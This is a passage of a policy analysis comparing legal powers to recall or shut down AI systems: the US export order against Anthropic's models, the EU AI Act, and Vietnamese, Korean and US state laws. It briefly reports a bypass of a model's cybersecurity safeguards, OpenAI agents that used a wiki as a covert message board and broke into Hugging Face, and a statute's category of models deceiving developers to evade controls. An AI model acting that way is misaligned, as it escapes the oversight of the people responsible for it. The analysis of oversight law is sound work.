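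In November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished the update, NHTSA opened a recall query into it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents occurred after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true, since later updates may have fixed in the spring what the previous November's update did not. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, is also looking into the violations, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

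California can suspend a company immediately over an open federal recall, but that ground is of limited use against this kind of failure. The DMV learns of a recall quickly, because a company must send it the defect report on the day it files the report with NHTSA. But a company that updates its fleet before filing, as Waymo did, can point out that no car still runs the old software. The ground is most useful when cars are still waiting for a fix, whereas Waymo's cars had already received one that may not have worked.

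Waymo has said that it would welcome further talks on how recall procedures should apply to driverless-car software, which changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Those talks should cover when someone outside the company tests a remedy. Regulators tested the 737 MAX remedy before the aircraft carried passengers again. NHTSA opened its inquiry into Tesla's remedy more than four months after the update began, and into Waymo's after almost a year. A staged test with a stationary school bus would take an afternoon, and a regulator could require Waymo's cars to pass it before they drove near schools again at the start and end of the school day.

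## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

California could suspend Cruise because the company needed a state permit to run driverless taxis, but no American authority issues permits for AI models. When the federal government wanted two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The order took effect immediately and threatened criminal penalties, and Anthropic withdrew both models the same evening. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

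### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests they identify as dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch days earlier, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a reprint of a Financial Times report.

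Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, told the company about the problem, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials. Digital Today, relaying a Politico report, says the administration asked Anthropic to take both models down itself within 24 hours, and Anthropic refused.

Anthropic received the formal letter ordering it to suspend access at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., so Anthropic carried out its legal duty in under five hours. Many accounts say that it had 90 minutes to comply. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at the company said that the 90 minutes came from a phone call at 1 p.m. that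 day, in which officials cited a national security threat but gave no details. The call had no legal force. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 names. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the permission also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because the Commerce Department could list every organisation that would use it.

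The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. The company said it would restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

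### How an export rule reached users inside the United States

The letter came from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses such letters to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. It doesn't have to consult the public first. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

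The order reached people inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, if a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa asks Fable 5 a question from San Jose, and her use of the model counts as a release, Anthropic has exported technology to Canada and needs a licence. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents, who could still legally have used both models.

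They lost access because Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. Reddie suggests that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose. That's possible, but the company faced criminal penalties that evening and says it had hundreds of millions of users. Many people also reach its models through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for internal tools, automated agents and other software that might call the models indirectly, including any that automatically switch to a supplier's newest model. A narrower shutdown would have required information that Anthropic probably didn't have.

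Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers had an alternative, unlike many Philips patients. But the order still interrupted work the government presumably wanted to continue. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

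### A doubtful legal basis

Bloomberg published the letter containing the order on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so Perez's description of the directive as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated was true on the night of the order but no longer is. Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that could help military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) believed the department had never before used its power over emerging technology.

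The regulation is a poor fit because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The larger doubt is whether using a model remotely counts as an export at all. Fable 5 users send questions and receive answers but never see the model's weights. According to the Harvard essay, BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone doesn't count as a release.

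The department could reply that a user can learn a good deal about a model by questioning it. Developers can train a new model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay compares questioning a model to running software whose source code the user can't read. An expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the running program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes such programs. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make access to a program a controlled release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

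Rozenshtein finds the government's position plausible on its face. He argues that an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. That would justify controlling such answers, but it supports a ban on the whole model only if the safeguards can't block them, which the two sides disputed. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that members doubted the existing law covered it.

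No court has resolved the question. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. Anthropic did not join the suit. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

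### The seven questions

The letter answers some of the seven questions clearly and leaves others to events.

| Question | In the letter | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| What is the trigger? | A risk of use by foreign military intelligence, with no supporting facts | Officials learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| Who decides? | The Commerce Secretary | Lutnick, after the White House and Amazon's chief executive had become involved |
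| What duty follows? | Get a licence before giving foreign nationals access | Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone |
| By when? | Immediately | Under five hours |
| On what condition does the system return? | None stated | A new classifier and promises to the government |
| Who checks? | Not stated | CAISI tested the safeguards, and Lutnick decided |
| What sanction applies? | Criminal and civil penalties | None, because Anthropic complied |

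The difference between the two answers in the table's first row matters to other developers. A company could check its own model for the kind of weakness Amazon found, but it can't easily predict when officials will decide that a weakness creates a risk of foreign military use. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including some from competitors, and reported that they could find the same software flaws. Those models stayed available. If Anthropic is right, either the finding was too minor to justify a shutdown or the government had reason to look at other products too. However, the comparison is Anthropic's own, and CAISI's reported agreement was about the strength of the safeguards.

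At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said assessing models was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). The government hasn't published an assessment that explains why a model its own agencies had tested before launch became too dangerous three days later. New evidence such as Amazon's report can justify a change of mind, but outsiders can't judge whether the report was serious enough.

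The conditions for lifting the restriction were also unclear. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI chief, said publicly that the administration wanted it lifted once Anthropic had fixed the weakness. But the letter that lifted it also relied on broader promises. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic made these promises in addition to training a better classifier. The FAA, by contrast, published its conditions for the 737 MAX's return to service and took comments on them before making them final.

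Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The commitments are therefore more than voluntary, because Anthropic could lose its newest models again if Commerce itself decides that the company has broken its commitments.

On 18 June, a bipartisan group of four House members asked about most of these gaps in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked who could restore access, on what criteria, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute on emerging technology requires. Kessler answered at the July hearing that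 there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one for the kind of letter the department had sent.

### Was the government right to act?

Trump adviser David Sacks said that before issuing the order, officials warned Anthropic about the weakness, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sacks said the weakness made a cyberweapon usable and that the government acted "reluctantly". In CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*, Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat advanced AI cyber capabilities as a national security issue, but warned against disadvantaging American companies and the people who defend networks.

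There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on incomplete evidence. The FAA waited for more data after the Lion Air crash, and a second aircraft crashed. A government with good reason to think a public model can help people attack hospitals or power grids shouldn't have to complete a year of rulemaking before responding. Anthropic's refusal also shows the limits of voluntary requests, since a company that has just launched a product has strong reasons to find the evidence against it unconvincing.

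Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow weakness that exposed minor, already known software flaws. It argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to such techniques, so requiring withdrawal after each discovery would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It didn't object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, provided a statute created that power and the process was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Amodei had called for such a power in an essay days before the letter arrived. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that he also wanted mandatory testing by a qualified third party.

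The two sides therefore agreed that the government should sometimes be able to stop a model, but disagreed about how much evidence it needs and what it owes the company. Anthropic has the better argument on the second point. EASA also acted on preliminary findings when it ordered the Airbus rollback, but its directive identified the faulty software version and specified what airlines should install instead. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence but not what to repair.

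Other critics objected to the use of export control. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the Financial Times that it was "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it cut off allied governments just when they needed the models for cyber defence. *The Anthropic episode*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggests that officials applied the order to foreign nationals everywhere because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, asks whether the government can now switch off an American model whenever anyone reports a weakness.

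Some also suspected political motives. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth linked the June order to that dispute in a post on X, although the administration maintained that the two were unrelated. Outsiders can't establish the motive, but it would have mattered much less if the government had published a threshold beforehand and applied it to every developer.

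### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". By 9 July the company had released the model more widely.

The request was not backed by an order. Perez traces it to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor. President Trump had also signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The relevant section says that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

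OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request for a staggered launch, whereas the Anthropic order was enforceable. The delay also disrupted customers less, because the model was not yet in general use and no customer's product stopped working. Asking for a limited launch is probably the better approach when the government knows about a problem in time.

But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models offline after the competitor turned down a similar request. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had complained that Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order, although its framework was voluntary. In July, Kessler told the House committee more directly that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway. American medical device makers recall products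 voluntarily under a similar threat, but Congress gave the FDA its recall power and defined when the agency can use it, whereas nobody has established that export law covers access to a chatbot.

Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same month. Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier model releases, but told the committee he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

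Anthropic has proposed something closer to a trigger. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for the seriousness of techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The scale would score each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
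- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of the four criteria, because weaker models could do the same thing. A technique that let beginners attack many kinds of system with a single widely shared prompt would score high on all four. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most serious cases as soon as it had confirmed their severity. The proposal of 30 June set no score at which a developer must take a model offline, and it does not require the Commerce Department to consult the scale before sending another letter.

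## The EU AI Act, with the Vietnamese and Korean laws

The EU has roughly the kind of statute that Anthropic called for after the June order. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets authorities restrict AI products or take them off the market, and it requires companies to stop some dangerous systems themselves. But most of these duties to stop don't apply yet in December 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

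Those duties mostly concern high-risk AI systems. The Act's high-risk category covers listed sensitive uses, such as sorting emergency patients or screening job applicants, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces separate rules for general-purpose AI models, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### Recall, withdrawal and the stop button

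Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces Article 3, which defines recall and withdrawal. A recall is any measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. A withdrawal is any measure aimed at preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Both definitions depend on the aim of the measure, so a recall still counts as one even if it misses half the copies.

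Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", which brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The instructions for use must describe the oversight measures. The deployer chooses who oversees the system, and Perez notes that no public authority has any power over the button.

The Act doesn't define a safe state. Stopping is usually safe for a system that ranks job applicants. A system that sorts emergency patients can be stopped safely only if enough nurses are on duty to sort them by hand, which the software company can't guarantee.

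### Who must stop a high-risk system, and who must report

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that considers, "or has reason to consider", that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. The provider judges for itself whether these duties apply, but the phrase "has reason to consider" limits its discretion a little, because an authority can later argue that the provider had the evidence and should have concluded that its system was in breach.

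Article 26(5) puts a more direct duty on the deployer. If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it "shall suspend the use of that system". It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the national market surveillance authority, without undue delay. The wording refers to danger from using the system as instructed, so a hospital that had been using the software for a purpose its maker never intended could argue that the duty to suspend didn't apply.

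Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority. The Act defines these as incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established a likely link between the system and the incident. The outer limits, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, are:

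- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach affecting people in several countries.

An American reactor operator has four hours to report that it has started a shutdown its licence requires. The comparison makes the reactor rule look somewhat better than it should, because a shutdown is often easier to recognise than the cause of a bad AI decision. But a first report doesn't need to establish the cause.

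### What the authorities can do

Under Article 79, if a national authority finds that a risky AI system breaches the Act, it must require the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough in that time, the authority must provisionally ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system.

Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, the problem that the House committee saw in the 737 MAX. The authority must require the company to remove the risk even though it has broken no rule. But the measure has less effect across borders. If the Commission upholds one country's measure against a system that breaches the Act, every member state must restrict that system. Perez points out that for a compliant system, the Commission decides only whether the national measure was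 justified, though it may propose others.

Article 83 covers missing paperwork, such as a safety marking or technical file. If the company doesn't fix this, the authority must restrict the system or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, which Eduverse hosts online in consolidated form, caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches by companies, and at €35 million or 7% for prohibited uses of AI.

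### Which of these apply in December 2026

| Article | What it does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Requires a built-in stop | Postponed |
| 20 | Requires the provider to correct, disable, withdraw or recall | Postponed |
| 26(5) | Requires the deployer to suspend use | Postponed |
| 73 | Requires the provider to report serious incidents | In force on paper, probably with nobody to bind yet |
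| 79 | Lets authorities act against risky systems that breach the Act | In force, for breaches of rules that already apply |
| 82 and 83 | Let authorities act against compliant but dangerous systems, and over missing paperwork | In force on paper, probably with nothing to cover yet |
| 93 and 101 | Let the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a provider that refuses | In force since 2 August 2026 |

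The postponed articles start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

It is less clear whether Articles 73, 82 and 83 apply to any system yet. They took effect on 2 August 2026 with most of the Act, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. But they concern "high-risk" systems, and the test for what counts as high-risk is in a postponed section. The most natural reading is that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, so these articles have no systems to apply to, though a court could disagree.

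The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. That is a good reason to postpone the rules on accuracy or testing, which companies can't easily meet without standards. It is a much weaker reason to postpone Article 26(5), because a hospital doesn't need a technical standard to stop using software that it believes is endangering patients. The Omnibus postponed whole sections at once, so it delayed simple duties like this one along with the complicated ones.

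Many systems will remain exempt from the duties even after 2027. A high-risk system that reached the market before the new dates comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Its provider can keep selling copies of the unchanged version to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption spares companies from certifying thousands of existing products at once, but it also gives them a reason not to redesign a flawed one, since a significant redesign would trigger every duty in the Act.

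Authorities can enforce a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems intended for that purpose and those that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. An authority that found an app in breach could use Article 79 to require its withdrawal or recall within 15 working days. The ban also imposes a continuing duty on providers, who must take reasonable steps to correct any way around their safeguards that they learn of. No comparable duty applied to Anthropic when Amazon reported the weakness in Fable 5.

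### A death in an emergency department

Suppose that in March 2028 a Belgian hospital uses software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A small Dutch company makes the software using a general-purpose model from a large American developer. The company first sold it in January 2028, so the Act's duties apply. Assume the software isn't a medical device, so the separate reporting rules of device law don't apply.

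On Monday the company updates the software. On Tuesday night the software ranks a woman with unusual chest pain near the bottom of the list, and she dies after a four-hour wait. The nurse overseeing the software could have switched it off, but Article 14 does not specify when she must.

On Wednesday morning a consultant reads the logs, finds two more patients whom the software ranked too low, and suspects the update. The hospital now has reason to consider the software dangerous, so it must stop using it. Because someone has died, it must immediately tell the Dutch company, then any importer or distributor and the authority.

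The company then has to decide whether its software breaches the Act. If it has reason to think so, it must act immediately and inform its other customers. The Belgian hospital has no duty to warn other hospitals that use the product, so they depend on the company's notice, and each must then judge for itself whether to suspend use. If the company blames the nurses and sees no breach, Article 20 may not require it to warn the other hospitals.

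The company has up to ten days to report the death, and Article 73 gives the authority seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. The other hospitals could therefore still be using the faulty version more than two weeks after the woman died, even if everyone met their deadlines. A conscientious company would move much faster, but the deadlines exist for companies that won't. By contrast, airlines had to replace the faulty A320 software before the next flight.

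Under the EU AI Act, nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped running. Perez describes the Act as a chain of notifications in which each duty links two neighbouring parties and none requires this check. A hospital could notify everyone it has to and turn off the screen at its triage desk while the same rankings still feed a list that doctors consult on the wards. The provider must tell the authority what corrective action it has taken, but the report needn't include a check of the result. By contrast, a reactor crew can tell which mode the plant is in by reading its temperature.

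The Omnibus comes closest to requiring confirmation, in the new Article 75c. If the American developer had sold the triage product itself, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it instead of a national authority. After formally finding a breach, the Office can order the developer to correct it, and the developer must then describe the measures it has taken. The Belgian hospital would still answer to its national authority and would have no such duty.

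The Act doesn't state when the hospital may switch the software back on. Presumably it can do so once it no longer has reason to think the software dangerous, which in practice will often be when the company says it has fixed the fault. If the fix is a "substantial modification", a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance, the software needs a new assessment. For listed uses other than biometrics, the provider carries out that assessment itself, so no outsider has to test the triage software the way regulators tested the repaired 737 MAX.

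The duty to act can also fall on a company with little ability to act. Under the Act, a firm that relabels or substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If a local contractor had rebranded the Dutch product for Belgian hospitals, the contractor would have to correct or disable it. The Dutch company would have to cooperate with the contractor and give it technical access, but Perez notes that those duties concern assessing the system and don't explicitly include stopping it.

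### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

If the fault were in the American developer's model, only the Commission could act against it. The national authority could ask the AI Office for information it had failed to get from the developer, and the Office would have 30 days to supply what it considered relevant.

Article 93(1)(c) allows the Commission to request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a structured dialogue normally comes first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing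 access to a model.

A European version of the June order would therefore have a clearer legal basis than Lutnick's letter. But the article leaves a lot to the Commission's discretion, because it sets no level of risk at which the Commission must act, no deadline for the provider, and no condition for the model's return. It also isn't clear what recalling a model involves, because Article 3 defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems, and a model is only one part of a system. A court would probably apply those definitions to models too, but downloaded copies would still be hard to recall.

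The Commission has a second enforcement route when a company builds a product on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most such products. The Office can order corrective action and enforce the order with daily penalties. The penalty provision is clumsily worded, but the ceiling appears to be 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover. Before restricting or recalling a product, the Office must notify the authority of the country concerned. It must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, and can reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments.

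### Measure 4.2 of the Code of Practice

Providers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act's rules on models. For models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale, signatories commit under Measure 4.2 to keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary", unless they determine that the risks are acceptable. These risks include people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.

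Measure 4.2 binds a signatory only if the signatory itself determines that the risk is unacceptable. If a signatory learned of a weakness like the one Amazon found, but judged the weakness narrow and the remaining risk acceptable, as Anthropic did in June, the measure would require nothing of it.

The signatory's judgment isn't final, though. The Commission can evaluate the model, disagree, and use Article 93. It must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. In practice, the Code should at least lead the company to record why it thought the risk acceptable, which would help an investigator later. The European Union described such codes in the Omnibus as having limited legal effect, and following one doesn't create a presumption that a company complies.

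### The first uses of the Commission's powers

The Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Cornelißen reports that in late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that weren't already in informal contact with it. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. The Commission didn't disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

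In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. It had filed an incident report with the Commission, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when the report arrived. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days, so lateness is harder to prove than under Article 73, which sets deadlines in days.

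On 11 September Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not used this power, and Cornelißen considered a recall unlikely though no longer unthinkable. The remark may still have had some effect, just as the FDA's unused recall power seems to influence device makers.

Recalling or withdrawing a model also accomplishes nothing if it was never on the market, and some of the most worrying models may be of this kind. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the model with the broadest confirmed role was an internal research model that had never been released. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models that companies use only internally. If so, the Commission could ask for information or order the company to reduce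 the risk.

### Italy and ChatGPT in 2023

In spring 2023, before the AI Act became law, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy after a breach exposed some users' data. The Garante objected that OpenAI told users too little about what it did with their data, processed personal data on a large scale to train its models, and had no way of checking users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

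The Garante then said the service could return if OpenAI published privacy information, let people exercise their data rights and stated its legal basis for processing their data. OpenAI complied, and Italians regained access about a month after losing it. The Garante had an established statute and, unlike Lutnick, told the company what to fix. But it could only require remedies under data-protection law, so OpenAI didn't have to show that ChatGPT gave safe or accurate answers.

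That power remains because the AI Act leaves data-protection law in place. If the Belgian hospital's incident happened in December 2026, the data-protection authority might be able to stop the software for misusing patients' records, but not merely for ranking patients badly.

### Vietnam and Korea

Vietnam and South Korea have laws that let an authority seek a stop to a running AI system. They differ from the EU's over who has to act:

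| | EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Vietnam, Article 12 | Korea, Article 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act or endangers people | A serious incident | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Must the organisation using the system stop? | Yes, on its own judgment | No, but it must record and report the incident and help to fix it | Yes, if an agency asks it to, unless it has good cause not to |
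| Can an authority intervene before the company fails to act? | It can require action, but normally imposes its own ban only afterwards | Yes, "when necessary" | Yes |
| Condition for restarting | None stated | None stated | None stated |

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. Under Article 12, after a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. State agencies can also require a suspension, a recall or a reassessment. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility for stopping a system in any national law he examined.

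It would still not have fully protected the Belgian hospital's patients, because the hospital would have had to report the death but could have kept the software running until the company or the state told it to stop. The company's only deadline is "promptly." Article 12 applies only after a serious incident, so it doesn't help an agency that learns of a dangerous fault before anyone gets hurt.

The law does give agencies that preventive power over older systems. Systems already running in March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time they may keep operating unless the authority determines that they risk causing serious harm, in which case it can request their suspension or termination. Until September 2027, the authority could therefore request that a Vietnamese hospital stop using its existing triage software before any incident. After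 that, the transitional power lapses and Article 12 applies only once an incident has occurred.

Korea's emergency shutdown power comes from an older law, the 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. Article 60 lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, user or provider of the technology to activate a shutdown if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. For the triage software, the health ministry could ask the hospital and the software company on the same day, without waiting for a report or completing an evaluation. The EU Act has no provision that works as quickly.

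Article 60 is weak on preparation. The science minister may publish standards for emergency shutdown and recommend that companies adopt them, but companies don't have to build the capability. A company with no quick way to carry out a valid request might then claim good cause for not complying. The power is also spread across the whole central government, and Perez doubts that it could cope with a real emergency without a dedicated institution behind it. An agency that had never used the power would have to decide within hours which system was responsible, who ran it and whether the harm was imminent.

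Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, didn't fix this. Operators must manage risks and monitor and respond to safety accidents, and those providing high-impact AI must assign people to oversee it. If an investigation finds that an operator has broken the Act, the science minister can order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it for disobeying. Such an order is no substitute for an emergency stop, because it can come only after an investigation has found a violation. The new Act mentions emergency shutdown only once, in a provision on funding research into how to make it work.

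## US incident-reporting laws and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The head of a Korean government agency can ask a company to shut down an AI system to prevent imminent harm. US states that regulate frontier models require reports instead. In California and New York, a developer that loses control of a model may have to tell the state, but those laws do not let officials order it to shut the model down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security that power.

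Reactor operators have a duty to shut down and to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that they have started shutting down. A report only gives officials information, and they need authority from another law to act on it.

### What the states require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event count:

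- someone steals or alters a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

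New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature repealed the first version and replaced it with one that closely follows California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describes the law's purpose as increasing transparency and having developers take care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
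|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to halt the model | None | None |

If a developer loses control of a model on 1 March, someone is hurt, and the company finds out the same day, it must report the incident to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer can keep the model running in both cases.

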